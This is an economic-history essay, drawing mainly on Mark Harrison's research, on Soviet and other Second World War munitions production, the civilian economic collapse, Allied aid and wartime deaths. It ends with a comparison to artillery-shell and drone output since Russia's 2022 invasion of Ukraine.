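The cost of a tank at Factory 183 fell by 68% between 1940 and 1943. More than half of that drop came by 1941, before the factory had flow lines at Nizhny Tagil, so the new methods were not the only cause. The first few tanks of any model are expensive to make, as the first American aircraft and ships of each model were. The cost fell by 46% from 1941 to 1943, when the redesign and the flow lines took effect.

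Factories that joined later had to go through much of the same process. In 1942 a T-34 from Factory 174 cost nearly twice as much as one from Factory 183. By 1944 the gap had shrunk to about 25%. Switching to the T-34-85 raised the cost at Factory 183 by only 4%, probably because most of the tank stayed the same.

Part of the fall in ruble costs may have been due to lower factory profits rather than greater efficiency. In the spring of 1942, the deputy prime minister Anastas Mikoyan investigated what the army was paying for weapons. He found different prices for identical products and very large profit margins, and the government began to push prices down.

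Labour time is not affected by this problem, and it also fell sharply, so the savings were mostly real. According to an online history exhibit from Harvard University, the time needed to build a T-34 halved between 1941 and 1943, falling about as much as the cost did at Factory 183. Official figures that Harrison considers representative also show fewer hours per unit for other weapons, including a rifle, a machine gun and two bombers.

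### Output per worker in the arms industry

For the arms industry as a whole, Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, estimates value added at constant 1937 values:

| Specialized arms industry | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added (billion rubles) | 10.5 | 16.8 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| Workers (millions) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Value added per worker (rubles) | 6,019 | 8,939 | 14,108 | 16,616 | 18,135 |

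Value added in the Soviet munitions industry grew by a factor of 2.3 in 1942, but by only 24% in 1943 and 9% in 1944. Over the four years it grew fivefold, while the number of workers rose by about 60%, so value added per worker tripled. Value added grew faster than the fourfold rise in total munitions output, probably because factories used less material for each weapon.

Many of the new workers had little experience. Women's share of industrial jobs rose from 41% in 1940 to 53% in 1943, as the army called up men. Arms factories relied less on forced labour than mining or construction did. Of the 853,000 workers the government moved into arms production in 1942, about 68,000 were prisoners. As in American aircraft plants, better organization seems to have more than made up for the loss of skilled workers.

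Longer hours explain some of the increase. In Soviet engineering and metalworking, a wider group of industries, value added per worker in 1944 was 2.9 times its 1940 level, while value added per hour was 2.1 times its 1940 level. If hours in the arms plants rose by a similar amount, their output per hour slightly more than doubled. Some of that gain was probably recovery from the fall in productivity just before the war.

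The number of arms workers is also uncertain. Soviet agencies did not report it directly, so Harrison roughly estimated it from the industry's prices and costs. If Mikoyan's price cuts made factories seem more efficient than they were, the estimate would be too low and would overstate output per worker. The fall in hours per weapon is separate evidence of a large rise in productivity, but it cannot confirm that output per worker trebled.

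Each arms worker produced far more than before, but in the rest of industry value added per worker fell by 17% between 1940 and 1944. Supplying the arms plants with steel, fuel and power took more labour than it had before.

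## The collapse of the rest of the Soviet economy

Soviet arms factories nearly quadrupled their output between 1940 and 1942, while the civilian economy that supplied them shrank by more than half. Harrison estimated each sector's production from more than 250 data series on physical output in industry and agriculture, along with records of prices and employment. The table gives each year's output at 1937 prices, excluding sales taxes and subsidies.

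| Billion rubles at 1937 prices | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | Change, 1940–42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | 10.5 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 36.7 | +269% |
| Military services | 7.9 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 18.7 | 18.6 | +120% |
| Civilian industry | 64.5 | 26.1 | 27.8 | 32.6 | 35.2 | −60% |
| Agriculture | 69.9 | 27.4 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 47.3 | −61% |
| Construction | 10.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | −70% |
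| Transport and communications | 19.3 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 14.9 | −47% |
| Trade and catering | 11.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 | −66% |
| Civilian services | 46.4 | 28.2 | 30.6 | 37.7 | 35.3 | −39% |
| Depreciation | 13.6 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 11.7 | −14% |
| GNP | 253.9 | 166.8 | 185.4 | 220.3 | 209.1 | −34% |

Between 1940 and 1942, the combined output of defence industry and the armed forces rose by 38 billion rubles, while the output of the civilian sectors fell by 123 billion. Much of what the civilian sectors still produced also went to the war, since soldiers needed food and arms plants needed steel. The resources left for households, investment and civilian government, after adding net imports and subtracting everything the military used, fell from 210 billion rubles to 73 billion, or by 65%.

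### Occupation and diversion

The civilian economy shrank partly because Germany occupied much of the country and partly because the government moved people and materials into the war effort. No source separates the two exactly, but Harrison's employment figures allow a rough split. The working population under Soviet control fell from 86.8 million in 1940 to 54.7 million in 1942, a loss of 32.1 million. Over the same period, the armed forces and arms plants gained 7.2 million people. Civilian sectors therefore lost about 39 million workers, 18% of which is explained by the net move into the armed forces and arms plants.

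This split understates how much labor the war effort took from the civilian economy. Soldiers who died or were captured by the Germans in 1941 and 1942 had also left civilian jobs, but they no longer appear in the workforce. The split also counts steelworkers and farmers as civilians even when they were supplying the army.

The loss of workers accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in output in both agriculture and civilian industry. The rest came from a drop of about a fifth in output per worker in each sector. The army had taken horses and machinery from the farms as well as men, and by the end of the war four out of five collective farmers were women. One of them, from a farm near Moscow, recalled that eight or ten women would harness themselves together to pull a plough.

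Harrison estimates that people in unoccupied Soviet territory consumed about 40% less than before the invasion. Losing an average part of the country need not have lowered consumption per person in the rest. The occupation still explains some of this, because Germany had taken valuable farmland and mines in Ukraine, but much of the fall reflects how heavily the government drew on the territory it still held.

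### How prices hid the size of the war effort

Food became desperately scarce even as long production runs made weapons cheaper. Cash in circulation nearly tripled during the war, but by 1943 the quantity of goods in retail trade had fallen to 36% of its 1940 level. The government controlled prices in state and cooperative shops, so most of the inflation occurred in the markets where collective farmers could legally sell their own produce at uncontrolled prices.

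| Prices, 1940 = 100 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence products | 66 | 61 | 59 |
| State and cooperative shops | 129 | 148 | 175 |
| Collective-farm markets | 560 | 1,020 | 820 |

Between 1940 and 1943, weapon prices fell by about 39%, while food prices on the farm markets rose to about 10.2 times their 1940 level. Market food therefore became about 17 times as expensive relative to weapons. This is the most extreme comparison; average retail prices rose about 3.6-fold, or roughly sixfold relative to weapons. In 1943 the farm markets supplied only a quarter of retail goods, valued at 1940 prices, but accounted for two-thirds of retail spending.

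Sukharevskii, the head of national accounts at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning commission, reported in January 1945 that the military share of spending did not show how far the economy had mobilized, because weapons had become cheaper and consumer goods more expensive. His office therefore calculated the share at both current and prewar prices, using net material product, which measures the output of goods and leaves out final services such as health care. Harrison (1993) traces these calculations through Gosplan's archives in *Soviet National Accounting for World War II*.

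| Billion rubles | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net material product, current prices | 368 | 329 | 416 |
| Defence spending, current prices | 70 | 125 | 146 |
| Defence share, current prices | 19% | 38% | 35% |
| Net material product, 1940 prices | 368 | 224 | 252 |
| Defence spending, 1940 prices | 70 | 128 | 147 |
| Defence share, 1940 prices | 19% | 57% | 58% |

Defence took 38% of Soviet output in 1942 when measured at current prices, and its share then fell. At 1940 prices, it took 57% in 1942, and its share rose slightly in 1943.

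Most of this gap comes from the non-defence economy. Output for non-defence uses fell from 298 billion rubles in 1940 to 204 billion in 1942 at current prices, or 96 billion at 1940 prices. The quantity of goods had fallen by 68%, but higher prices made the fall look like 32%. Cheaper weapons explain little of the gap. Defence spending in 1942 was almost the same at 1940 prices as at current prices, because the military budget also paid for food and other items that had become more expensive.

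Falling weapon prices did hide growth within the arms industry itself, where the official index showed output rising 2.5-fold instead of fourfold. Together with the collapse of the other sectors, this makes the Soviet Union the clearest wartime example of relative prices concealing a fast sector's growth. It is more extreme than the Baumol effect, which only requires other sectors to improve more slowly.

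Harrison considers the share at current prices useful too, because it shows how harmful it had become to take anything more from civilians. A ton of grain mattered far more to a hungry population in 1943 than it had in 1940, which limited how much more the government could take.

Even the higher official figures were probably slightly too low, because Soviet price indexes lagged behind changes in quality. Harrison estimates the burden at 61% of GNP in both 1942 and 1943. Underestimating it could have encouraged politicians to demand still more from an exhausted population, but Harrison found no evidence that the official reports directly influenced decisions about resources.

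### When mobilization went too far

Arms plants employed only 2.7 million people in 1942, but they depended on many more. A tank factory needs steel, the steelworks needs coal, and the miners need bread. Harrison traced these needs through the economy and found that 17.3 million civilians were working directly or indirectly for the war. Including the army and navy, the war effort employed 52% of the working population, up from 16% in 1940.

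At first the government gave the army and arms plants almost everything it could, and output of steel and fuel fell as steeply as output of consumer goods. The arms plants were then in constant danger of stopping for lack of metal, power or food for their workers. Total investment in 1942 was about zero, as factories ran down their stocks of materials, although replacing worn-out buildings and equipment alone would have taken nearly 12 billion rubles a year.

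According to Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, the Soviet Union needed enough military output to replace the army's losses and enough civilian output to keep people alive and machines in repair. Harrison thinks that in 1942 it probably could not meet both needs. It chose to enlarge the army while its population and capital stock shrank, and Harrison doubts that it could have continued this for more than a few months.

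Soviet leaders understood the danger by the winter of 1941. They started emergency programmes for heavy industry and the harvest, but had little to spare for them while the army was still retreating. The victory at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43 and growing Allied aid freed resources for these programmes. In 1943 the total resources available, including imports, rose by 30 billion rubles, and the military received about 40% of the increase. In 1944 the total rose by a further 39 billion, of which the military received only 10%.

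Making more weapons also required restoring civilian production. At the end of 1943 Sukharevskii reported that the metal supply lagged far behind what the arms plants could process, so the growth of the war economy was forcing the country to invest more in metallurgy. The economy also became better coordinated that year, though Harrison considers this more a result of military success than a cause.

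### Why the economy did not collapse

Poor farming countries usually find it hard to mobilize for a long war. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) explains that if most adults work on farms that produce little more than their own families need, a government cannot take many of them away without causing hunger. Before the war, 57% of Soviet workers were in agriculture, and each produced only a third as much as a worker elsewhere.

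Russia's economy had disintegrated in the First World War for related reasons. Factories switched to weapons and made fewer of the goods that peasants wanted to buy. Peasants then had less reason to sell food, so the cities went hungry, and revolution followed.

Stalin's government had since forced peasants into collective farms, causing a famine that killed millions. The state now took its share of the harvest first and left the farmers to live on the rest. During the war it took a larger share of the grain than in 1940. Hunger was widespread, but the cities avoided general famine, except for besieged Leningrad. In this narrow sense the system worked as Stalin had intended, although farmers bore much of the hardship.

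The war effort depended on people's loyalty as well as on food supplies. Harrison's 2005 chapter uses a simple model of how individuals decide whether to support it. In the model, people can do their duty or look after themselves by stealing food, deserting, or claiming land in the hope that a German victory will let them keep it. A few thieves do little damage, and as their numbers grow, the risk of punishment at first rises, which deters others. But each additional thief also leaves less for the war effort and makes defeat more likely, so everyone else has less reason to stay loyal. Beyond a certain point, people gain more from disloyalty than from loyalty, and the war effort collapses.

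Signs of this appeared in 1941 and 1942. Crowds looted public property in Moscow when they wrongly believed that Stalin had fled, and some farmers secretly agreed how to divide the collective fields before the Germans arrived. Stalin made disloyalty more dangerous by executing people for spreading defeatist rumours and by punishing the families of soldiers who surrendered. German policy also made disloyalty less attractive, because it offered Russians almost nothing.

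The model shows how a modest further loss could have brought down the Soviet economy while it was still producing huge numbers of weapons. Harrison acknowledges that the model cannot show how close the economy came to collapse, and this uncertainty is central to the argument about Allied aid.

### How much Allied aid mattered

The United States supplied the Soviet Union with $10.7 billion of goods under Lend-Lease, and Britain added about $1.3 billion. Net imports equalled 5% of Soviet GNP in 1942 and 10% in both 1943 and 1944. The 1943 figure replaces Harrison's cruder 1988 estimate of 18% of national income. If the military used all the imports, the war took 56% of domestic output in 1942, instead of 61%, and 51% in 1943, which makes 1942 the hardest year by this measure.

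The best-known Soviet figure is much lower. In 1947 Nikolai Voznesenskii, the head of Gosplan, wrote that Allied deliveries had come to only about 4% of domestic production. *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945* (Harrison 1993, preliminary draft) points out that Voznesenskii was comparing industrial deliveries with industrial output, and did not make clear which years the figure covered. Later writers often treated the figure as comparing all aid with the whole economy.

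Many Western historians argued that such percentages understated the importance of the aid, because the Soviet Union could not have made the goods it received. Early shipments were mainly weapons, but from 1943 most of the aid was vehicles, machinery, metals, fuel and food. In 1944 imports supplied a quarter of the army's food and fuel by value, and an eighth of its equipment. Havlat's master's thesis, *Western aid for the Soviet Union during World War II*, puts aid at roughly 10% of Soviet resources overall but between a third and a half of the supply of certain materials.

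In a draft, Harrison questions whether these goods were irreplaceable. Without American trucks and radios, the army would have relied more on horses and dispatch riders. It would still have been able to move, though more slowly, and would have fought less effectively. Aid also freed Soviet resources for other uses, so a shipment of trucks could indirectly provide more food or coal for civilians.

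The draft suggests that, without aid, about half of the loss would have come out of military spending. If the same split is applied to Harrison's later figures for 1943, losing the aid would have cut military spending by 8% and everything else by 10%. The 10% cut would have fallen on a population already starving in places.

Timing is the main objection to calling the aid decisive. About 57% of Lend-Lease shipments by value arrived in the second half of 1943 and in 1944, after the Soviet victories at Moscow, Stalingrad and Kursk. Wynn concludes in *Lend-Lease* that the aid came too late to decide the outcome but considerably sped up the German retreat. According to HistoryNet, Western authors long agreed that the aid had made little difference in 1941 and 1942, and documents from Moscow archives have since provided new evidence on the question.

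Harrison thinks the Soviet economy was so near collapse in 1942 that even the 5% it received in aid that year helped to stabilize it. Nikita Khrushchev recalled Stalin saying several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without aid. The evidence that aid shortened the war and relieved hunger is fairly strong. Whether aid prevented defeat in 1942 depends on how much further the economy could have shrunk before people gave up, which nobody can measure.

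### Hunger and deaths

Official rations covered about half the population, mainly soldiers and public employees. Bread supplied 80–90% of the rations' calories. Only a privileged minority of essential workers could live on their rations alone, and everyone else needed food from a vegetable plot, a canteen or the expensive farm markets. Collective farmers mostly had to feed themselves from what the state left them and what they grew on their own plots.

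Consumption per worker reached its lowest point in 1943, at about three-fifths of the 1940 level, and recovered to four-fifths in 1944. Food supplies improved more slowly because harvests were poor and the government had to feed people in recaptured territory before farms there could produce much. Britain had cut consumption by 16% without lasting damage to health, but the Soviet cut was more than twice as deep and began from a much lower standard of living.

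The death rate away from the fighting rose from 18 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 24 in 1942, though Harrison considers these figures incomplete. In Siberia, it reached 29 per 1,000 in the towns and 21 in the countryside. The national rate had fallen to 9 by 1945. According to Harrison, the rate fell after 1942 because the most vulnerable people had already died, not because conditions had improved.

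Hunger and related causes killed about a million people in Leningrad, two-fifths of its prewar population. In the labour camps, one prisoner in five died in 1942. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely across Soviet-held territory that year, or more than 700,000 in total.

An expert commission of the Soviet state statistics committee put the country's war deaths at 26.6 million. The true figure could be as low as 23.9 million, because the commission may have counted some emigrants as dead. About 8.7 million were military deaths. More than 13 million people died prematurely in the territories Germany occupied, where its forces looted, enslaved and exterminated the population. Most civilian deaths were therefore due to the occupation, and economic mobilization explains only a minority of all deaths.

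### The slow recovery after the war

The Soviet Union had recovered all its prewar territory by the end of 1944, but in 1945 its GNP was still 18% below the 1940 level, with agriculture 32% below and civilian industry 45% below. Arms production fell by 30% that year while civilian industry grew by only 8%, so the resources freed from arms production did not quickly become civilian goods. A new famine in 1946 killed between 1 million and 1.5 million people.

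People who had saved money during the war also lost much of it. Peasants had accumulated cash by selling food at high prices, and in 1947 the government replaced the currency on terms that confiscated most of these savings. Britain and the United States had also relied on forced saving, but their households could later spend the money.

Harrison estimates that the war destroyed at least a quarter of the Soviet Union's physical assets and 18–19% of its human capital, the value of its people's working skills. Productivity grew faster than usual after the war, but it took nine or ten years to recover half of the loss and until the mid-1970s to recover about 90%. Total output never returned to its prewar path. Harrison concludes that the Soviet Union was the only victor to suffer a large and lasting economic setback. The government also kept much of the wartime arms industry, including the plants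 in the Urals and Siberia, and continued to spend a much larger share of national income on defence than the main Western powers did.

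## How the three surges compare

American munitions output grew 28-fold between 1940 and 1944, while British and Soviet output each grew about threefold. Most of that gap comes from America's low starting point. In 1940 the United States had by far the largest economy of the three but made less than half as many munitions as Britain.

### Growth rates on one scale

Raymond Goldsmith's estimates, reprinted in Harrison's 1988 article, value every country's weapons at American prices of 1944:

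| Munitions output, $ billion | 1935–39 average | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Britain | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |

Dividing each year's output by the previous year's gives the annual multiplier, *m*. At that pace, output doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *m* months:

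| Multiplier (months to double) | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.0 (8) | 4.4 (6) | 1.9 (13) | 1.1 (83) |
| Britain | 1.9 (13) | 1.4 (26) | 1.2 (41) | 1.0 (–) |
| Soviet Union | 1.7 (16) | 1.4 (28) | 1.2 (42) | 1.1 (62) |
| Japan | 2.0 (12) | 1.5 (21) | 1.5 (21) | 1.3 (29) |
| Germany | 1.0 (–) | 1.4 (24) | 1.6 (18) | 1.3 (36) |

The first American multiplier is rough, and could be anything from 2.4 to 3.8 if Goldsmith rounded to the nearest half-billion dollars. But the general pattern is clear. Output more than quadrupled in 1942, almost doubled in 1943 and then nearly stopped growing. The largest increase in dollars, $18 billion, came in 1943, even though the multiplier had already fallen by more than half.

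Harrison's revised indexes show Soviet output growing fourfold from 1940 to 1944 instead of 3.2-fold, and British output growing by 65% in 1942 instead of 38%. These corrections are far too small to close the gap with the United States.

The choice of starting year matters more. Soviet output in 1944 was 10 to 11 times its 1937 level, according to Harrison, because much of the build-up came before 1940. American output grew 140-fold from its 1935–39 average, but that figure mostly reflects how little the country made before the war.

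The next table divides Goldsmith's munitions figures by Harrison's GDP estimates, which makes the low American starting point clearer. The two sources use prices from different years, so the ratios are useful for comparing countries but are not shares of GDP.

| Munitions output per $1,000 of GDP | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.6 | $4 | $16 | $27 | $28 |
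| Britain | $11 | $19 | $25 | $30 | $32 |
| Soviet Union | $12 | $24 | $42 | $46 | $44 |
| Japan | $5 | $10 | $15 | $23 | $32 |
| Germany | $16 | $15 | $20 | $32 | $39 |

The United States had the lowest figure in both 1940 and 1944, but the highest figure was about ten times as large in 1940 and only 1.6 times as large in 1944. The American surge was the fastest because the country started with almost no munitions industry and had a very large economy to draw on.

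The American plateau of 1944 was partly a choice. Output of tanks and self-propelled guns fell from 38,500 to 20,500 that year and output of other guns fell by more than half, while combat aircraft output rose by 37%. Donald Nelson of the War Production Board wrote that the country had local shortages of workers but never an overall one. The 1944 multiplier therefore does not measure how fast American factories could have increased output if the armed forces had wanted more of everything.

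### The delay before peak output

American munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, when it nearly equalled that of all the country's allies and enemies combined, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. British output peaked in early 1944 and Soviet output later that year. But output rose slowly towards the end of each surge, so the date of the peak is a poor guide to how long the main expansion took.

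A better measure is the time from the moment munitions became the overriding priority until output came close to its peak:

- **United States:** about 19 months, from Pearl Harbor to July 1943, when output was at least 86% of its peak.
- **Soviet Union:** about 17 months, from the German invasion to the last quarter of 1942, when output was within 5% of its peak.
- **Britain:** about two years, from Churchill's appointment in May 1940 to the spring of 1942, when output was within 18% of its peak.

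All three countries had a head start. Britain had been building shadow factories since 1936, the Soviet Union already had a large arms industry, and American aircraft makers had been expanding for foreign customers. A country without such preparations would probably need longer.

Central planning does not explain how fast the priority industries grew. Harrison's 1988 article finds that both the United States and the Soviet Union took about 18 months to set up a coherent system of control, by which time most of the growth had happened. Japan also centralized its economy heavily, but mobilized late. Harrison's 1998 comparison concludes that detailed controls mattered less than keeping food, fuel and materials moving between the parts of an economy under stress.

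### How quickly national income shifted to war

Harrison also compares each country's largest two-year rise in the military burden, shown in the middle column of this table. The last column gives an estimate, based on the same data, of how much military spending itself grew, as a percentage of GDP at the start of the two years.

| Country and years | Rise in military share of national income (percentage points) | Rise in military spending (% of starting GDP) |
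|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1940–42 | 44 | 23 |
| Japan, 1942–44 | 43 | 40 |
| Britain, 1939–41 | 38 | 49 |
| United States, 1941–43 | 31–32 | 44 |
| Germany, 1939–41 | 29 | 33 |
| Italy, 1939–41 | 15 | 14 |

The Soviet Union ranks first in the middle column and fifth in the last one. Its military spending rose from 17% of 1940 GDP to 40%, but GDP fell by a third, so the military share reached 61%. Nearly half of the 44-point rise in that share came from the fall in GDP. Britain and the United States added more military spending relative to their starting GDP, and growth in total output covered much of the increase.

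The last column is approximate, especially for Britain, Italy and Japan, because their shares are based on current prices and their GDP figures on constant ones. British and Soviet military spending also includes supplies from abroad.

### Where each country found the resources

The three Allies drew on the five possible sources very differently:

| Source | United States | Britain | Soviet Union |
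|---|---|---|---|
| Idle workers and plant | Large at first | Moderate | Almost none |
| Productivity in war plants | Large gains in aircraft and ships | Output per worker up about 60%, 1941–44 | Value added per worker about tripled, 1940–44 |
| Lower consumption | Little change per person | Down 16% | Down about 40% per person |
| Lower investment | Main civilian sacrifice | Substantial cuts | Total investment about zero in 1942 |
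| Net imports | None, as a net exporter | 17% of national income in 1940 | 10% of GNP in 1943 |

Higher productivity in war plants is the only source that all three used heavily.

The countries also moved very different shares of their workers into the war effort. According to Harrison's 1988 article, the armed forces and the industries most closely tied to the war, such as engineering, shipbuilding and chemicals, together employed 35% of American workers, 45% of British workers and 54% of Soviet workers by 1943. The United States still made $4,200 worth of munitions that year for each member of its armed forces, compared with $2,300 in Britain and $1,300 in the Soviet Union. Harrison attributes the small American workforce in war industry to productive, well-organized factories.

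### Whether GDP predicted weapons output

In 1942 Soviet GDP was about two-thirds of Germany's, but Soviet factories made 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns while German factories made 6,200. On this evidence, the size of an economy seems to be a poor predictor of how many weapons it can produce.

Comparing tanks alone exaggerates the difference, however, because the Soviet Union concentrated on weapons for its army. Aircraft, warships and their equipment made up only 33% of Soviet munitions in 1944, compared with 65% of German munitions that July, according to Harrison's lecture slides. In 1942 Germany also built 244 submarines, while the Soviet Union completed 19 major warships of all kinds. In Goldsmith's totals, which include every type of weapon, Soviet munitions output that year was 35% above Germany's. That lead is still remarkable for the smaller economy, but it is much smaller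 than the four-to-one lead in tanks.

GDP became a better predictor of munitions output as the war went on. In 1940 the United States had the largest economy of the five countries in Goldsmith's table but ranked fourth in munitions output. In 1942 it ranked first, but Germany, with the second-largest economy, ranked fourth. By 1944 the two rankings matched exactly: the United States, Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain and Japan. GDP set a rough limit on what each country could produce, and how close a country came to that limit depended on when it mobilized and how much sacrifice it required of civilians. This pattern is based on only five countries and isn't a precise rule. Italy, which Goldsmith's table omits, never came close to its limit.

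Harrison argues that income per head mattered as well as total GDP, because a poor country needs most of its people to grow food. Germany's wartime occupations offer some support for this. Germany took as much food from France as from all the Soviet territory it occupied, even though it had invaded the Soviet Union partly to obtain food.

Harrison's 2004 paper tests the idea on 14 cases from the two world wars. It measures how much the government's or the military's share of GDP rose in each country's first full year of fighting. Countries with twice the income per head raised the share by about 19 percentage points more. Income, distance from the war and a separate allowance for the Soviet command economy explain about four-fifths of the variation.

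That result depends on the allowance for the Soviet Union, which applies to no other case and so effectively removes the country from the test. Without the allowance, the equation explains only 43% of the variation, and the effect of income is no longer statistically significant.

Total output grew more in richer economies during the wars, but many of them, including the United States, Canada and Australia, were also far from the fighting. When Harrison controls for distance, the effect of income on growth disappears. We therefore cannot tell from this evidence how much these economies benefited from being rich and how much from not being invaded.

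**Larger coalitions.** The combined GDP of the Allied great powers was twice that of the Axis powers in 1941 and 3.1 times in 1944. Harrison concludes that military skill and surprise explain most of the early Axis victories, but that the larger coalition's economic strength decided the war after 1941. The Allies could absorb mistakes, replace their losses and share resources. This account fits Goldsmith's figures, in which the Allies made 3.6 times as many munitions as Germany and Japan in both 1942 and 1943.

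Economic size took time to matter. In 1939 Britain and France together had a larger GDP than Germany and Austria, but Germany defeated France within weeks of attacking in May 1940. In *Economics of the World Wars*, Broadberry and Harrison (2008) therefore claim only that resources won the two world wars "given time".

The historian Richard Overy objects that this kind of explanation leaves out moral, political, technical and organizational factors. Broadberry and Harrison reply that these mattered less than in earlier wars, because both sides kept huge armies fighting despite terrible losses. They also warn against applying the pattern to other periods. Before 1914 most economies were too poor to devote half their income to war, and since 1945 nuclear weapons have given even small or poor countries a way to acquire enormous destructive power.

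The Soviet Union's success is the hardest to explain by economic size, because its economy was smaller than Germany's and it fought most of the German army. Harrison notes that the degree of mobilization mattered most on this front. If Germany had devoted 60% of its output to the war and the Soviet Union only 30%, Germany would have won.

### Germany's late surge

A government can spend a very large share of national income on its armed forces without getting a surge in weapons output. German munitions output did not grow between 1940 and 1941, although military spending rose from 40% to 52% of national income. Much of the money went on soldiers instead of weapons. In 1942 Germany spent 0.9 marks on munitions for every mark of military pay, while Britain spent £2.70 for every £1 and the United States $3.90 for every $1.

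German output then doubled between 1942 and 1944. Germany's own armaments index rose even faster, more than tripling between early 1942 and July 1944 despite Allied bombing. Many historians credit Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942. His ministry cut the number of weapon types, reduced design changes and made firms share technical knowledge. In May 1942 the government also ordered that cost-plus contracts be replaced with fixed-price ones, which let firms keep some of the money they saved.

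*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) disputes this account. It points out that Speer's officials deliberately chose two months of low output as the base for their index. The index also counted weapons from occupied countries and repairs to old equipment. A well-known estimate that output per worker more than doubled comes from dividing this inflated output by the number of arms workers in Germany alone.

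Budrass, Scherner and Streb examined annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. The government had introduced fixed-price contracts for aircraft in 1937 and ordered the industry to concentrate on a few models in 1938. The firms' labour productivity rose mainly before 1942, probably because they learned from experience. Later output growth came largely from more workers and machines. The published version of the study, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2009), also finds that output and productivity grew more steadily than the official index suggests.

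The audits are strong evidence against a sudden change in aircraft production, which made up about 40% of German armaments output. They provide less evidence about Speer's effect on tanks or ammunition, because the air ministry kept control of aircraft production until March 1944. The 2005 paper acknowledges that other industries may have been different.

Germany also relied heavily on the countries it had conquered. Net imports reached 17% of its national income in 1942, and by 1944 it held about 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced labourers. Growth in its own output paid for at most a third of the increase in its military spending.

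### Italy and Japan

Italy and Japan also tried to put war production first, but neither could secure the imported fuel and raw materials it needed. Allied blockades increasingly cut off these supplies.

Italy's military spending peaked at 23% of national income in 1941 and then fell. Its output of combat aircraft dropped from 3,500 in 1941 to 2,800 in 1942. Over the whole war it built about 3,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, roughly what Soviet factories made in six or seven weeks of 1942. Harrison attributes the failure partly to lost imports and partly to Italian firms' reliance on craft production.

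Japan's munitions output surged sixfold between 1940 and 1944, growing faster than Britain's or the Soviet Union's, although from a much lower base. Combat aircraft output rose from 3,200 in 1941 to 21,000 in 1944, helped by a switch to mass production. But Japanese GDP barely changed between 1941 and 1944, so Japan made the extra weapons almost entirely by diverting resources from other uses. Tank output fell by nearly two-thirds as production shifted to aircraft and ships.

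The surge did not last. In 1945 monthly aircraft output was about 40% lower than in 1944, warship output was about 70% lower and GDP fell by a quarter. Bombing contributed to the collapse, so the loss of imports cannot explain all of it.

Britain also depended on imported food and fuel, but it kept its sea routes open and received American supplies. Germany, Italy and Japan relied mostly on the territories they had conquered and shared little with one another.

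## Artillery shells and drones since 2022

The war economies of the 1940s put weapons ahead of almost everything else. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Europe have tried to multiply their output of 155 mm artillery shells, a fairly simple weapon that NATO armies fire from howitzers, without putting the rest of their economies on a war footing. By March 2026, American shell output was only 2.6 times its level at the time of the invasion. Ukraine, a much poorer country, increased its drone production from a few thousand in 2022 to more than two million in 2024.

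### Shell output and the official targets

The American figures are rates per month, while European officials usually quote totals per year.

| | United States, per month | Europe, per year: official figures | Europe, per year: outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 28,000 | – | 300,000 (February) |
| 2024 | 40,000 | 1.4–1.7 million (capacity by year-end) | At most 600,000 |
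| 2025 | 40,000 | 2 million (forecast) | 2 million not expected until 2027 |
| 2026 | 36,000 (March) | Over 2 million (February) | – |

The US Army repeatedly missed its production targets for 155mm shells. It planned to make 70,000 to 80,000 a month by the end of 2024, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. Its next goal was 100,000 a month by October 2025. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that in July 2025 output had been stuck at 40,000 a month for nearly a year, and that the Army moved the deadline to the spring of 2026. That spring it was making 36,000 a month, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

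American shell output grew by nearly 50% a year until late 2024, then levelled off at less than half a million shells a year. British and Soviet munitions output grew at a similar pace in 1942, but those industries were already enormous. The United States has sent Ukraine more than three million shells, according to Vandiver (2026), and would need about seven years to replace them at the March 2026 production rate.

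Europe has done better, but how much better is disputed. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, forecast production of about two million shells for 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*. In February 2026 he told Interfax-Ukraine that output was over two million a year (*Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine*, 2026). Output was around 300,000 a year in February 2023, according to *Raising the boom*. If both figures are right, it grew about 1.9-fold a year for three years, as fast as American munitions output in 1943.

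Actual output may fall short of the European Commission's (2025) target, which was for production *capacity*, or what factories could make if they had enough orders, workers and materials. Earlier official claims were far too high. Šotová, Barca and Flis (2024), in *Why the EU Fails to Deliver on Arms Pledges to Ukraine*, compared the Commission's figure of 1.4 to 1.7 million shells with estimates of actual output, which were 600,000 at most. In November 2025 a Polish newspaper forecast that Europe would reach two million only in 2027 (as reported by Polskie Radio in *Europe's 155mm shell output seen hitting 2 million in 2027*, 2025). That would still mean growth of about 60% a year from 2023.

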